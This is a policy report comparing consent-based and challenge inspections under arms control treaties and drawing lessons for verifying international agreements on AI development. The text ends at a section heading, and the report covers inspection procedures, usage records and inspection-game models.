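# Consent-Based and Challenge Inspections: What Arms Control Shows About Verifying AI Development Commitments

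## What consent-based and challenge inspections are

An arms control inspection is a visit by officials of another state or an international body to check that a country is keeping a commitment about weapons. Treaties provide for two broad kinds. A consent-based inspection requires the host's agreement, given either case by case or through standing arrangements limited to sites the host has declared. In a challenge inspection, one party to the treaty demands a visit to a site it suspects, whether or not the host has declared it, and the host has agreed in advance not to refuse.

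This report covers how well consent-based inspections have caught cheating, why states have almost never invoked challenge inspections, and what both records imply for checking commitments about the development of artificial intelligence (AI). No AI treaty with inspections is in force, so any answer about AI is an inference from other fields or from technical studies.

Nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight (Uppsala University, 2026). States that do accept inspectors sometimes give them extensive access. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to another Uppsala University (2026) article. Both countries had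 agreed to these inspections, which shows that inspections can be intrusive even when the host consents.

### When the host consents

The most useful way to sort inspections is by the moment at which the host says yes.

A state may consent to each inspection separately. Any two members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can arrange inspections between themselves by mutual consent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, has also set up missions by consent. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, lists two that the Syrian government agreed to, one to investigate alleged chemical attacks and one to clear up gaps in what Syria had declared.

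The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, can seek access beyond its ordinary visits when it finds a state's information inadequate. This is called a special inspection. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency and the state must first consult, and the agency may then obtain access to additional locations "in agreement with the State". Special inspections therefore depend mostly on the state's consent, although a separate provision covers cases in which action by the state is essential and urgent.

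Most inspections rest instead on a declaration, a state's own list of the sites, materials or activities that a treaty covers. The host must give inspectors access to the listed places without negotiating each time. These visits are called routine inspections and imply no accusation. At a nuclear plant, inspectors compare the operator's reports with its records and measure the material, but they have access only to "strategic points" that the state and the agency have agreed beforehand. Some routine inspections come without notice, but they still differ from challenge inspections, which require an accusation and the freedom to name the place to be inspected.

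Complementary access extends the arrangement somewhat by letting inspectors visit further locations at short notice, for instance to check that a site holds no undeclared material or to resolve an inconsistency in the state's reports. It applies to states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extension of nuclear safeguards. The IAEA may not use it "mechanistically or systematically" to verify everything a state has reported. In certain cases, a state that cannot provide access must try to satisfy the agency by other means or at a neighbouring location.

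A state consents to challenge inspections when it joins the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member may request an inspection of any location under another member's jurisdiction or control and have it conducted "anywhere without delay". The OPCW's inspectors carry it out, not the accuser's, and the organisation's governing council can stop it only by a large majority. The legal scholar Masahiko Asada reviewed the detailed rules about eight years after the convention entered into force. In *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, he found no right of refusal, no exempt type of site and no quota on requests. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, calls the system a "safety net" alongside routine inspections, intended to catch what a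 state has not declared.

Finally, a victor or the UN Security Council can impose inspections without the host's real agreement. Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the standard case. Syria is harder to classify. In Trapp's judgement, it did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention freely, but neither was it a defeated state with no choice about the terms. Evidence from imposed inspections needs care because inspectors in Iraq had a mandate that no major power is likely to grant over its own AI industry.

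### What refusal costs

Even a challenge inspection requires the host to let inspectors in, so in that narrow physical sense every inspection short of an occupation is consensual. The important difference between these arrangements is what happens if the host refuses.

A state that declines a visit it never agreed to accept has broken no rule, though other states may find the refusal suspicious. A state that turns inspectors away from a declared site has broken the agreement under which it declared the site. A state that refuses a challenge inspection is in breach whatever the building contains. This is much of the purpose of challenge inspections, because the accuser can show a violation without proving what is inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same logic for AI. An agreement could define non-cooperation as a procedural violation,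 and the other parties could presume, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, that it conceals a substantive one.

Still, a state that breaches its obligations faces only the consequences that other states are willing to impose. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA reported in September 2022 that it had had no access to the Yongbyon nuclear site or anywhere else in North Korea since April 2009. Refusal is also an option for states that are not isolated. The American law that implements the chemical convention lets the President deny an inspection that may threaten national security interests. Asada points out that using this power to refuse a challenge inspection would put the United States in breach.

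The host can also limit inspectors' access. It must give them the greatest degree of access that its constitutional rules on property and searches allow, but no more. It may not use those rules to conceal a violation, though Asada doubts how well that condition would hold in practice.

### What counts as detecting cheating

When people argue over whether inspections work, they often have different achievements in mind.

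Routine inspections are poorly suited to finding a hidden site because they start from the host's own list of sites. Asada bases much of the case for challenge inspections on this weakness. But the accusing state has to specify the site in its request for a challenge inspection, so somebody must have located it already, usually through intelligence. The right of challenge lets inspectors look inside a site that is already under suspicion. Asada concedes that even the Chemical Weapons Convention's system might reveal nothing if the relevant site is unknown.

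Routine inspections exist to find inconsistencies in a declaration. Inspectors compare reports with records, and records with the material on hand, and ask about any discrepancy. This works better for missiles, which are few and easy to recognise, and for nuclear material, which suits strict accounting. Trapp explains that chemicals mostly do not suit it, so chemical inspectors rely more on risk assessment and spot checks. A discrepancy shows that the declaration is wrong somewhere, but it may take years to establish whether the cause is a clerical error or a secret programme.

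The hardest part is producing proof that others accept. Tucker thought a challenge inspection was unlikely to find a "smoking gun" such as filled chemical munitions, and more likely to reveal a pattern of anomalies that strongly suggested a violation, which someone would then have to judge. Trapp describes how officials translate the legal question of whether a state is complying into technical questions that samples and measurements can answer, then translate the answers back using criteria that governments recognise. The last step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. For example, investigators attributed chemical attacks to the Syrian government, but the OPCW's members split over attribution and what to do next.

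It is not settled who decides whether a state has violated the convention. During the negotiations, the United States opposed giving this decision to the OPCW's political bodies. The convention has the organisation's Executive Council review the inspectors' report and "address" any concerns. Asada attributes this wording to the American objection, but Trapp infers from the council's decision-making rules that it can still decide whether a violation has occurred.

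How much doubt a government will tolerate is also a political choice. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 test-ban talks, in which Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from a seismological calculation. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

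### Protecting secrets, and watching from outside

A host that lets inspectors in will still want to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. Managed access rules let it shroud, limit or stage what inspectors see, provided it offers other proof of compliance. Under the chemical convention, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, log off computers, or have inspectors choose at random which parts of a site to enter. It must also make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. Under a similar rule in nuclear safeguards, managed access may not prevent the IAEA from obtaining credible assurance that a location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. British officials concluded from their own trial inspections that no building is too sensitive for some form of access, according to Tucker's volume.

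A chemical inspector may lose little evidence when a site logs off its computers, one of the measures on the chemical list, because traces of a chemical agent can remain in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning. But in a data center the computers hold most of the evidence, so managed access there would need some substitute for looking at them. Whether a substitute exists is a technical question that the record of chemical inspections cannot answer.

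States also monitor one another from outside, using their own satellites, signals intelligence and other tools, known as national technical means. Since the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, parties to several agreements have promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows that language for AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to cover whistleblowers, customs data, financial intelligence and the monitoring of energy use. It separates all of these from methods that depend on access, such as inspecting a data center or a chip factory. Outside monitoring often gives a state its reason to request a challenge inspection.

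### Inspection within a state and between states

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verification that differ in purpose and in practice. Panda and McKeon, who both work on nuclear weapons policy, object to the way writers on AI cite the IAEA and the INF Treaty almost interchangeably, although both sent inspectors to nuclear sites.

IAEA safeguards verify activity within a state. The agency examines a country's civilian nuclear programme to establish that it is civilian, and aims to detect in good time any diversion of enough material for a weapon. Arms control verification takes place between states, with each party checking whether the others are keeping to the limits they negotiated. Its methods vary by treaty. Verification under the INF Treaty was extremely intrusive, while the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works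 entirely at a distance.

The distinction affects what conclusions each record can support. A state under safeguards opens its plants to an agency and gets no right to inspect anyone in return, whereas the American inspectors at Votkinsk had Soviet counterparts in Utah. An agreement between the United States and China would presumably look more like the second arrangement, with each side weighing what it learns against what it reveals. The chemical convention combines the two, since an international body routinely visits industrial plants but a rival government can request a challenge inspection.

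Daley's model agreement for AI also works on two levels. National law would require laboratories and cloud providers to keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would check those records and request managed access when something looked wrong. Lessons from safeguards apply mainly to the record-keeping, while lessons from arms control apply mainly to what happens when one government doubts another. Panda and McKeon say that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though technology has also limited it, and they expect the same for AI.

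### What there would be to inspect in AI

A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months on many chips, that produces an AI model. Baker and colleagues focus on uses of computing power that occupy thousands of high-end AI chips for months. The chips sit in data centers, industrial buildings that need a lot of power and cooling. Training produces the model weights, a file of numbers needed to run the model. A training threshold is an agreed amount of computation above which a run must be declared or monitored, or is forbidden. Wasil and colleagues put the training computation of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

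Interest in inspecting AI development comes from a worry that compliance with agreements would be hard to verify. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warned that this difficulty might make AI agreements infeasible even if states could settle on the rules. *Verification for International AI Governance (2025)*, however, finds that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around checks that use chips or attached devices until research on them has advanced substantially. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspection of data centers can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. If they are right, the arms control record on physical inspection matters a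 good deal for AI agreements.

Three sample commitments will serve to test what inspections could do:

- No state conducts an undeclared training run above an agreed threshold.
- No state operates an undeclared data center above an agreed size.
- No one copies or releases the weights of certain models.

Enforcing the ban on undeclared data centers resembles the old problem of finding a hidden factory. The building draws power and gives off heat, and a state that suspects it exists could demand a visit. An undeclared training run is harder to detect because it can take place inside a known data center, on chips that did permitted work the week before. Inspectors would have to find the inconsistency in the operator's account of how it used the machines.

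The commitment on weights has the weakest arms control precedent. Weights can be copied without a factory and without moving the original, so an inspector who counts the copies one day learns little about how many will exist the next. Timing also matters more here. In Daley's words, a regime supplies "information, not a warning" if it discovers a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

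## What treaties allow and how often each right has been used

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997, and no member has ever requested a challenge inspection under it. Diplomats specified the procedure down to the hour and the metre, and most of the detail concerns how much time the host gets before inspectors enter the site.

### A chemical challenge inspection, hour by hour

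Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that doubts another's compliance can ask it for an explanation, directly or through the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. The other government has ten days to reply. Members should try this first "whenever possible", but they can request an inspection without doing so.

A country requesting a challenge inspection sends its request to the Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, requires the request to include the country to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the treaty provisions that may have been violated, and "all appropriate information" behind the concern. The requesting country can withhold the exact location at first,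 because the Director-General doesn't have to give it to the host until 12 hours before the inspectors are due to arrive.

Once it receives the request, the Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and only by a vote of three quarters of all its members. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead. Asada, writing in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), calls this a "red light" formula and points out that absences and abstentions work in the accuser's favour.

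Blocking a challenge inspection takes three quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31 votes. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected may take part, so if both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them don't vote to block it. Other matters of substance need two thirds of the Council's members, as Trapp notes, so a challenge inspection is harder to block than an ordinary decision is to pass. The Council may not delay the inspectors' preparations while it deliberates.

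The host receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. No inspector may be a citizen of the host country or the accusing country. The accuser may send an observer, whom the host should normally accept. If the host refuses, the final report records the refusal.

The next step is to set the inspection perimeter. The accuser has proposed one, which must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If the host accepts it, the inspectors must be there within 36 hours of landing. If the host objects, it has 24 hours to propose an alternative that encloses everything inside the original perimeter. It must still bring the inspectors to the alternative perimeter within 36 hours of landing, and the two sides can negotiate there for another 72 hours. If they still disagree, the host's perimeter becomes final.

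Disputing the perimeter gains the host only limited time. Whichever perimeter is adopted, the host must provide access inside the one the accuser requested no later than 108 hours after the team arrives. Including the notice period, Asada estimates that the host has at most about 120 hours, or five days, to prepare.

Within 12 hours of the inspection team's landing, the host must start recording vehicles that leave the site, and the inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. With the minimum notice, up to 24 hours can pass after the host learns of the inspection before anyone has to record what leaves. The host may then keep the log itself for up to another 24 hours, and Asada considers that log useless if the host is cheating. At the perimeter, the inspectors can photograph traffic, inspect departing vehicles under managed access, and take air, soil and wastewater samples in a strip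 up to 50 metres wide around the site. They may not search people or private cars on the way out, which matters little for a chemical reactor but would matter for AI inspections, because a person can carry model weights out on a drive.

Inside the site, the inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors can see in each building, using the managed access measures described earlier. Inspectors should start with the least intrusive method that could answer the question. The host can limit sample analysis to checking for particular chemicals listed in the treaty, or their breakdown products. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. The inspection may last up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. Without an extension, the whole process can take up to eight and a half days from the notice.

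Inspectors must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their main workplace. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the OPCW not to circulate confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report, due within 30 days of the inspection, covers the team's factual findings and how far the host cooperated. When the Council reviews the report, it also considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If so, the accuser may have to pay some of the cost.

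The timetable is much faster for declared plants. The host must bring inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours of landing, and the briefing before entry can last no more than three hours at most declared facilities. The host therefore gets the most time at undeclared sites, which are the ones challenge inspections are meant to reach. A five-day delay may be tolerable at a chemical plant because chemical traces linger, but a data center operator can delete logs in minutes.

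### How far the right extends

The right also covers a member's bases abroad. Asada applies this to Guantánamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba. Cuba could request a challenge inspection there. It would have to help the inspectors, and the United States would have to let them in.

The right to inspect is weaker when the site is in a country outside the treaty. A member with a facility there must take "all necessary measures" to get inspectors in, but if it fails, it need only show that it tried. Asada accepts this limit as legally unavoidable, though it could allow a member to keep weapons on a friendly non-member's soil. An AI agreement would have the same problem if a company from a member state trained models in a data center in a country that had not joined.

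Domestic law can also slow inspectors. A plant's owner may refuse them entry, and governments differ in how they can respond. Japan's law fines owners who refuse, which Asada thinks leaves more room for an inspection to fail than search warrants do.

### From "anytime, anywhere" to managed access

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union insisted on the right to refuse any inspection. UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a guide to the negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute, traces how this position changed. A 1972 draft treaty from the Soviet bloc provided for consultations and, as a last resort, referral to the UN Security Council. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that a treaty could include inspections on request, but the Soviet bloc took this to mean that the host could decline them. By 1982 the Soviet Union would let inspectors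 verify the destruction of weapons stockpiles, but it still did not offer mandatory inspections of suspected sites.

Western governments argued that nothing less would work. Satellites could not tell a chemical weapons plant from an ordinary chemical plant because the two looked much alike. Only the two superpowers had good satellites, and they might not share what they saw.

Vice-President George Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva on 18 April 1984. According to UNIDIR, a host could not refuse inspections of government facilities, which required 48 hours' notice, but it could refuse them at all other facilities. Only a five-member Fact-Finding Panel could start a mandatory inspection, and the United States and the Soviet Union would each have had a seat on it. These terms were much narrower than the draft's reputation as an open invitation to demand inspections "anywhere, anytime",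 as the Christian Science Monitor described it at the time.

The drafters had the Fourth Amendment in mind, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. But the split between government and private facilities favored countries with a large private chemical industry. The United States tried to fix this in 1986 by adding private facilities that supplied goods or services to a government. The Soviet Union wanted to include every private plant, along with those that American multinationals owned abroad. An AI agreement would face the same dispute if it opened government data centers to inspection and left out private ones.

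Moscow rejected the 1984 draft immediately. A Soviet pamphlet from that year, available from the Marxists Internet Archive, called it a ploy to rule out further progress. On 6 August 1987, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze accepted mandatory challenge inspections with no right of refusal, according to a Federation of American Scientists chronology. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *New Soviet proposals on chemical weapons and arms in space* that this was the first time Moscow had done so. Another of the federation's publications noted that the Soviets had agreed to all the major American verification demands of 1984 "contrary to expectations".

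Once the Soviet Union no longer objected, the United States began to have doubts. *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported signs that the United States might move towards managed access, which the British had proposed.

On 15 July 1991 the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia proposed a weaker inspection right than the British had wanted. The host and the inspectors would negotiate the perimeter, and the host would have the final say. Covington (1991) explained the proposal to American soldiers in *A Chemical Weapons Treaty*. He was the senior chemical officer on the Joint Staff, which advises the President on military matters. He wrote that talks over access could take up to six and a half days and that the host would keep "some right of refusal". He also maintained that "anywhere, any time" had always gone well beyond what Washington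 intended. The 1984 draft partly supports this claim, since it did not cover every building.

Secrecy seems to have been the reason for the retreat. CBW Events' *July 2021 selections* (2021), part of a documented chronology of chemical and biological weapons policy, cites unnamed Pentagon sources who worried that air samples from a factory could reveal the chemicals used to harden stealth aircraft's radar-evading material. Critics thought the proposal weakened verification too much. Martin Lancaster, a congressman who observed the talks, estimated that it would cut the treaty's verifiability to "no better than 10 or 15 percent". It is unclear what this percentage measures, but the objection was widespread. France drafted amendments to strengthen the text, reportedly with support from the Soviet Union and the other Western delegations. Covington reported that China and the non-aligned countries,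 to some surprise, liked the weaker version.

Even the co-sponsors seemed uncomfortable with the proposal. In 1991, a member of the British Parliament asked whether the government still supported inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". The minister, Douglas Hogg, replied that intrusive challenge inspections were essential, but he did not repeat the phrase (Hansard, 1991).

The chairman of the talks produced a final draft in June 1992, and the United States accepted it a month later. The resulting treaty still lets the host negotiate the inspection perimeter, but the host can no longer refuse access and must open the site within 108 hours, whatever the outcome of those negotiations. The notice period is 12 hours, down from 48 in 1984. The treaty also dropped the Fact-Finding Panel, which would have had to approve each inspection. The remaining body, the Council, can block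 an inspection but does not have to approve it.

The United States pushed hardest for intrusive inspections when it expected the other side to refuse them, and pulled back once inspectors were likely to visit its own laboratories. A country that leads in AI would have a similar reason to pull back. The chemical weapons case suggests that such a retreat need not be permanent, since the eventual treaty was stricter than the July 1991 proposal.

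### Nuclear safeguards, the test ban and biological weapons

The IAEA has turned to special inspections, which usually need the state's agreement, only twice. Romania's new government requested one in 1992, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

Complementary access is much more common. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice, or two hours if its inspectors are already at the site for another visit. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023) lists 140 uses of complementary access between July 2021 and June 2022. The IAEA also carried out 2,262 inspections and 676 checks of plant designs in that period, for a total of 3,078 activities. Pandemic travel restrictions were still easing, so the year may have been a little slow, but the total is close to the IAEA's usual level. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem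 and Maheshwari, 2026) puts that level at about 3,000 verification activities a year. Complementary access makes up less than 5% of the agency's visits.

States can also withdraw this right. Iran began applying the Additional Protocol provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021. In November 2022, the IAEA reported that it had not been able to conduct any complementary access there for more than 20 months. By then, 134 non-nuclear-weapon states had ratified the protocol, but Iran had only promised to apply it and could take back that promise.

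The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 reverses the chemical convention's voting rule. Any member could request an on-site inspection after a suspicious explosion, but the inspection would go ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council voted for it within 96 hours of receiving the request. Abstentions, which help an inspection go ahead under the chemical convention, would count against it here, and 22 of them would be enough to block it.

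Nobody has tested the rule, because the treaty has not entered into force, but the inspection procedures are already written. Part II of the treaty's protocol has 110 paragraphs on inspections, about half of them on how to conduct one, according to an outline from the Federation of American Scientists.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. According to UNIDIR, the official explanation is that the United States and Britain thought biological weapons too unpredictable to be of much military use, so undetected cheating would bring little advantage. The Soviet bloc opposed intrusive inspections anyway, and leaving them out allowed a quick agreement. UNIDIR is somewhat sceptical of this argument, since armies were also reluctant to give up chemical weapons and may have found verification a convenient reason for delay.

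Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, a member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made such a complaint in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine, but its proposal for an investigation failed to win enough votes.

### Quotas in Europe and between the superpowers

In Europe, the Stockholm Document of 1986 required 35 states to announce large military exercises in advance and allowed each to inspect another's territory on short notice. The host had to answer a request within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36. It could not refuse, but it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. The inspectors had 48 hours to complete their inspection.

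American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, the same month that Shevardnadze changed the Soviet position on chemical weapons. Starting in 1990, the Vienna Documents replaced the Stockholm rules, keeping the quota of three and adding visits to check what states had reported about their forces. In normal years, states made dozens of visits across Europe under these arrangements.

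The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990 limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Each state had to accept a quota of inspections at declared sites, in proportion to how many military units and sites it had. The treaty also allowed what it called challenge inspections outside those sites, but the host could refuse one if it offered reasonable assurance that no weapons limited by the treaty were there. Because of that right of refusal, this report does not count these as challenge inspections. States carried out thousands of inspections under the treaty before Russia suspended its participation in 2007. Russia withdrew in 2023.

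The INF Treaty also set quotas. The United States and the Soviet Union could each make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, for a total of 185 each. The quotas did not include the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk and in Utah, or visits to confirm initial declarations and the destruction of missiles. The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency to do the work. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the agency's own history, describes the mission as precedent-setting.

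START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed a dozen kinds of inspection at declared sites. A party with an urgent concern about some other place could request a special visit, but the host could decline and suggest another way to resolve it. The two countries most often cited as models of intrusive inspection thus never gave each other an unrestricted right to enter undeclared nuclear sites.

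New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Both sides used the right heavily, and the US State Department counted 328 inspections in total. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia declined to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, after nearly six years without inspections.

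| Right | Who may ask | Who may stop it | Notice | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection | Any member | Three quarters of the Executive Council, within 12 hours | At least 12 hours | 0 |
| IAEA special inspection | The IAEA | Usually the host, by not agreeing | Set in consultation | 2, of which the host refused 1 |
| IAEA complementary access | The IAEA | No one, while the Additional Protocol applies | 24 hours, or 2 during another visit | 140 in July 2021–June 2022 |
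| IAEA inspections of declared material | The IAEA | No one, at agreed points | Scheduled, short or none | 2,262 in July 2021–June 2022 |
| Test ban on-site inspection | Any member | Any 22 of 51 council members, by not voting for it | Arrival within 6 days of the request | 0 (treaty not in force) |
| Stockholm and Vienna Document inspections | Any participating state, within the host's quota | No one | About 36 hours | Dozens of visits in a normal year |
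| CFE inspections | Any party, within quotas | No one at declared sites; the host elsewhere | 36 hours | Thousands |
| INF short-notice inspections | Either side, 10 to 20 a year | No one | 16 hours | Hundreds, with other INF inspections |
| START I inspections | Either side, mostly within quotas | No one at declared sites | Usually 16 hours | More than 1,000 |
| New START inspections | Either side, 18 a year | No one | 32 hours | 328 |
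| Biological weapons complaint | Any member | Any permanent member of the Security Council | None set | 1 complaint, no investigation |

"No one" in the table means no one could lawfully stop the inspection. Governments have still refused or suspended inspections, as Russia did under New START.

### What a count of treaty texts adds

The Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, has compiled and coded a database of 99 mechanisms for checking compliance with arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the database done during a short research event, reports that the mechanisms come from 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues give the number of agreements as 33.

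The clearest result is that countries in two-party agreements usually inspect each other, doing so in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more members, they do so in only about half of the mechanisms, and international bodies handle the rest. Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer the practical reason that two countries can manage mutual visits, but a hundred would struggle to coordinate them. Findings from a neutral body are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

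Chennery and colleagues found that international bodies run only 21% of all mechanisms but nine of the 13 meant for challenges. About four in ten of the mechanisms run by international bodies are meant for challenges, compared with about one in 20 of those in which states inspect each other. The team concludes that the credibility of institutions matters when relations are hostile.

That conclusion goes further than the data support. International bodies appear almost entirely in agreements with many members, so the pattern may reflect the number of members and have little to do with credibility. With only thirteen cases, the share would also change considerably if coders had classified two or three provisions differently.

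The larger problem is that the database covers what states wrote down, not what they later did. It counts a right that inspectors have used thousands of times and a right that nobody has used as one mechanism each. It lists nine challenge mechanisms controlled by institutions, but the best known of them, the Chemical Weapons Convention's, has never led to an inspection. The database also doesn't show how often hosts refused inspections or whether the threat of one deterred cheating.

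The coding is more useful for questions about design. International bodies tend to have access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other concentrate on particular items, such as individual missiles. International bodies also use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states do, so an agency that wants cameras and sensors running continuously in data centers would find more precedents in multilateral treaties. All ten promises in the database not to interfere with national technical means are in bilateral treaties, so a government that wants legal protection for its satellites would have to look there.

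### Whether accusation explains the difference

Judging by the counts, states make heavy use of short-notice visits when a quota entitles them to a certain number, and hardly ever use a right that requires them to make an accusation. This pattern mostly holds, but some cases complicate it.

The frequently used inspections mostly go to declared sites, whereas challenge inspections can go anywhere. The European record counts against the idea that states avoid inspecting undeclared places mainly because they rarely know where to look, rather than because a request implies an accusation. Under the Stockholm Document, inspectors could ask to see an area the host had never listed, and states used that right. The IAEA used complementary access, which can also reach beyond the places where a state keeps nuclear material, 140 times in a year.

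The Stockholm Document also poses a problem for the accusation theory. Its text allowed a state to request an inspection where compliance was "in doubt", so every request formally implied suspicion, but governments soon treated these inspections as normal military business. With a limit of three a year, everyone expected the visits, and a state could make one without starting a diplomatic crisis. The important factor seems to be how the other side will take the request, which the treaty's wording only partly determines.

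The IAEA took a similar approach in Iran, where it used complementary access to visit three locations that it suspected of past undeclared nuclear work. Environmental samples from those locations contained uranium particles. A special inspection would have been a much stronger accusation, because the IAEA also uses complementary access in countries it does not suspect.

Members of the chemical convention have also raised doubts about one another in less confrontational ways. Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist who contributed to the same volume as Asada, reports in his chapter on the convention's first review conference that several states used the clarification procedures to settle their concerns.

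Mathews recalls that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year in the convention's early years, but none has ever taken place. In 2002, when the OPCW budgeted for 132 inspections of the chemical industry, even one challenge inspection would have fallen short of those expectations. Asada, however, sees deterrence as the central purpose of challenge inspections, and a deterrent can work without being used.

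The number of inspections measures how normal the practice has become, not whether it catches cheating. A government with a quota of 18 visits has reason to make all 18 even if it suspects nothing, because it gains nothing by leaving visits unused. This is a reason for an AI agreement to give each side a fixed number of short-notice visits to data centers from the start, so that a visit prompted by suspicion looks like any other. The quota would have to cover undeclared sites too, as the Stockholm rules did, to help find hidden data centers.

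## What formal models predict about inspection and refusal

Counting how often inspections are used cannot show whether they deter cheating. Mathematicians have worked on this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency began commissioning studies of it. They use inspection games, which model an inspector with limited resources and a host who may cheat and who plans around what the inspector is likely to do.

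Dresher wrote one of the field's founding papers, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In it, an inspector can examine only a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. Michael Maschler soon generalised the problem. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, recasts it as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler.

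### How often inspectors must come

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) introduces the basic result with Munich's public transport, where a passenger can pay the fare or risk a fine. Riding without a ticket stops being worthwhile once the fine, multiplied by the chance of meeting an inspector, equals the fare. Munich's actual figures were close to this break-even point.

For an arms treaty, let *b* be what a host gains by cheating undetected and *f* what it loses if caught. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors visit and *d* the chance that a visit to a cheating host finds the violation. Cheating is then detected with probability *pd*, and a cheater can expect to gain

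(1 − *pd*) × *b* − *pd* × *f*.

A host that complies gains nothing and loses nothing, so cheating doesn't pay when this expression is zero or less. Rearranging gives the minimum chance of a visit:

*p* ≥ *b* / ((*b* + *f*) × *d*).

Suppose a host gains 1 from undetected cheating and loses 4 if caught. If a visit always finds the violation, inspectors need to come only 20% of the time to deter cheating. If a visit finds it half the time, they need to come 40% of the time. If a visit finds it 20% of the time (*d* = 0.2), they must come every time, and below that detection rate even constant visits would not deter the host.

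The result assumes that the host knows these odds and weighs gains against losses. It also depends heavily on *f*, which other governments determine by how they respond. If the loss from getting caught is only 1 in the same example, the required chance of detection rises from 20% to 50%. Writers on AI verification often leave this term unspecified. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, acknowledges that its analysis ends at detection and does not identify what response would deter a violator.

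False alarms weaken deterrence, because a host that may be punished anyway has less to gain from complying. Avenhaus shows that they also make compliance unstable when the inspector decides visit by visit. If the host always complied, the inspector would do better to skip the visit and avoid accusing an innocent party, but then the host would do better to cheat. In his model, the inspector can restore compliance by publicly committing in advance to inspect every time and to a set rate of false alarms. Fixed quotas of visits commit an inspector in a similar way, which is a further argument for them.

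Officials and political scientists have complained that these models always treat a state as a potential cheat, even after it has ratified a treaty. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating.

### Running out of visits, and out of time

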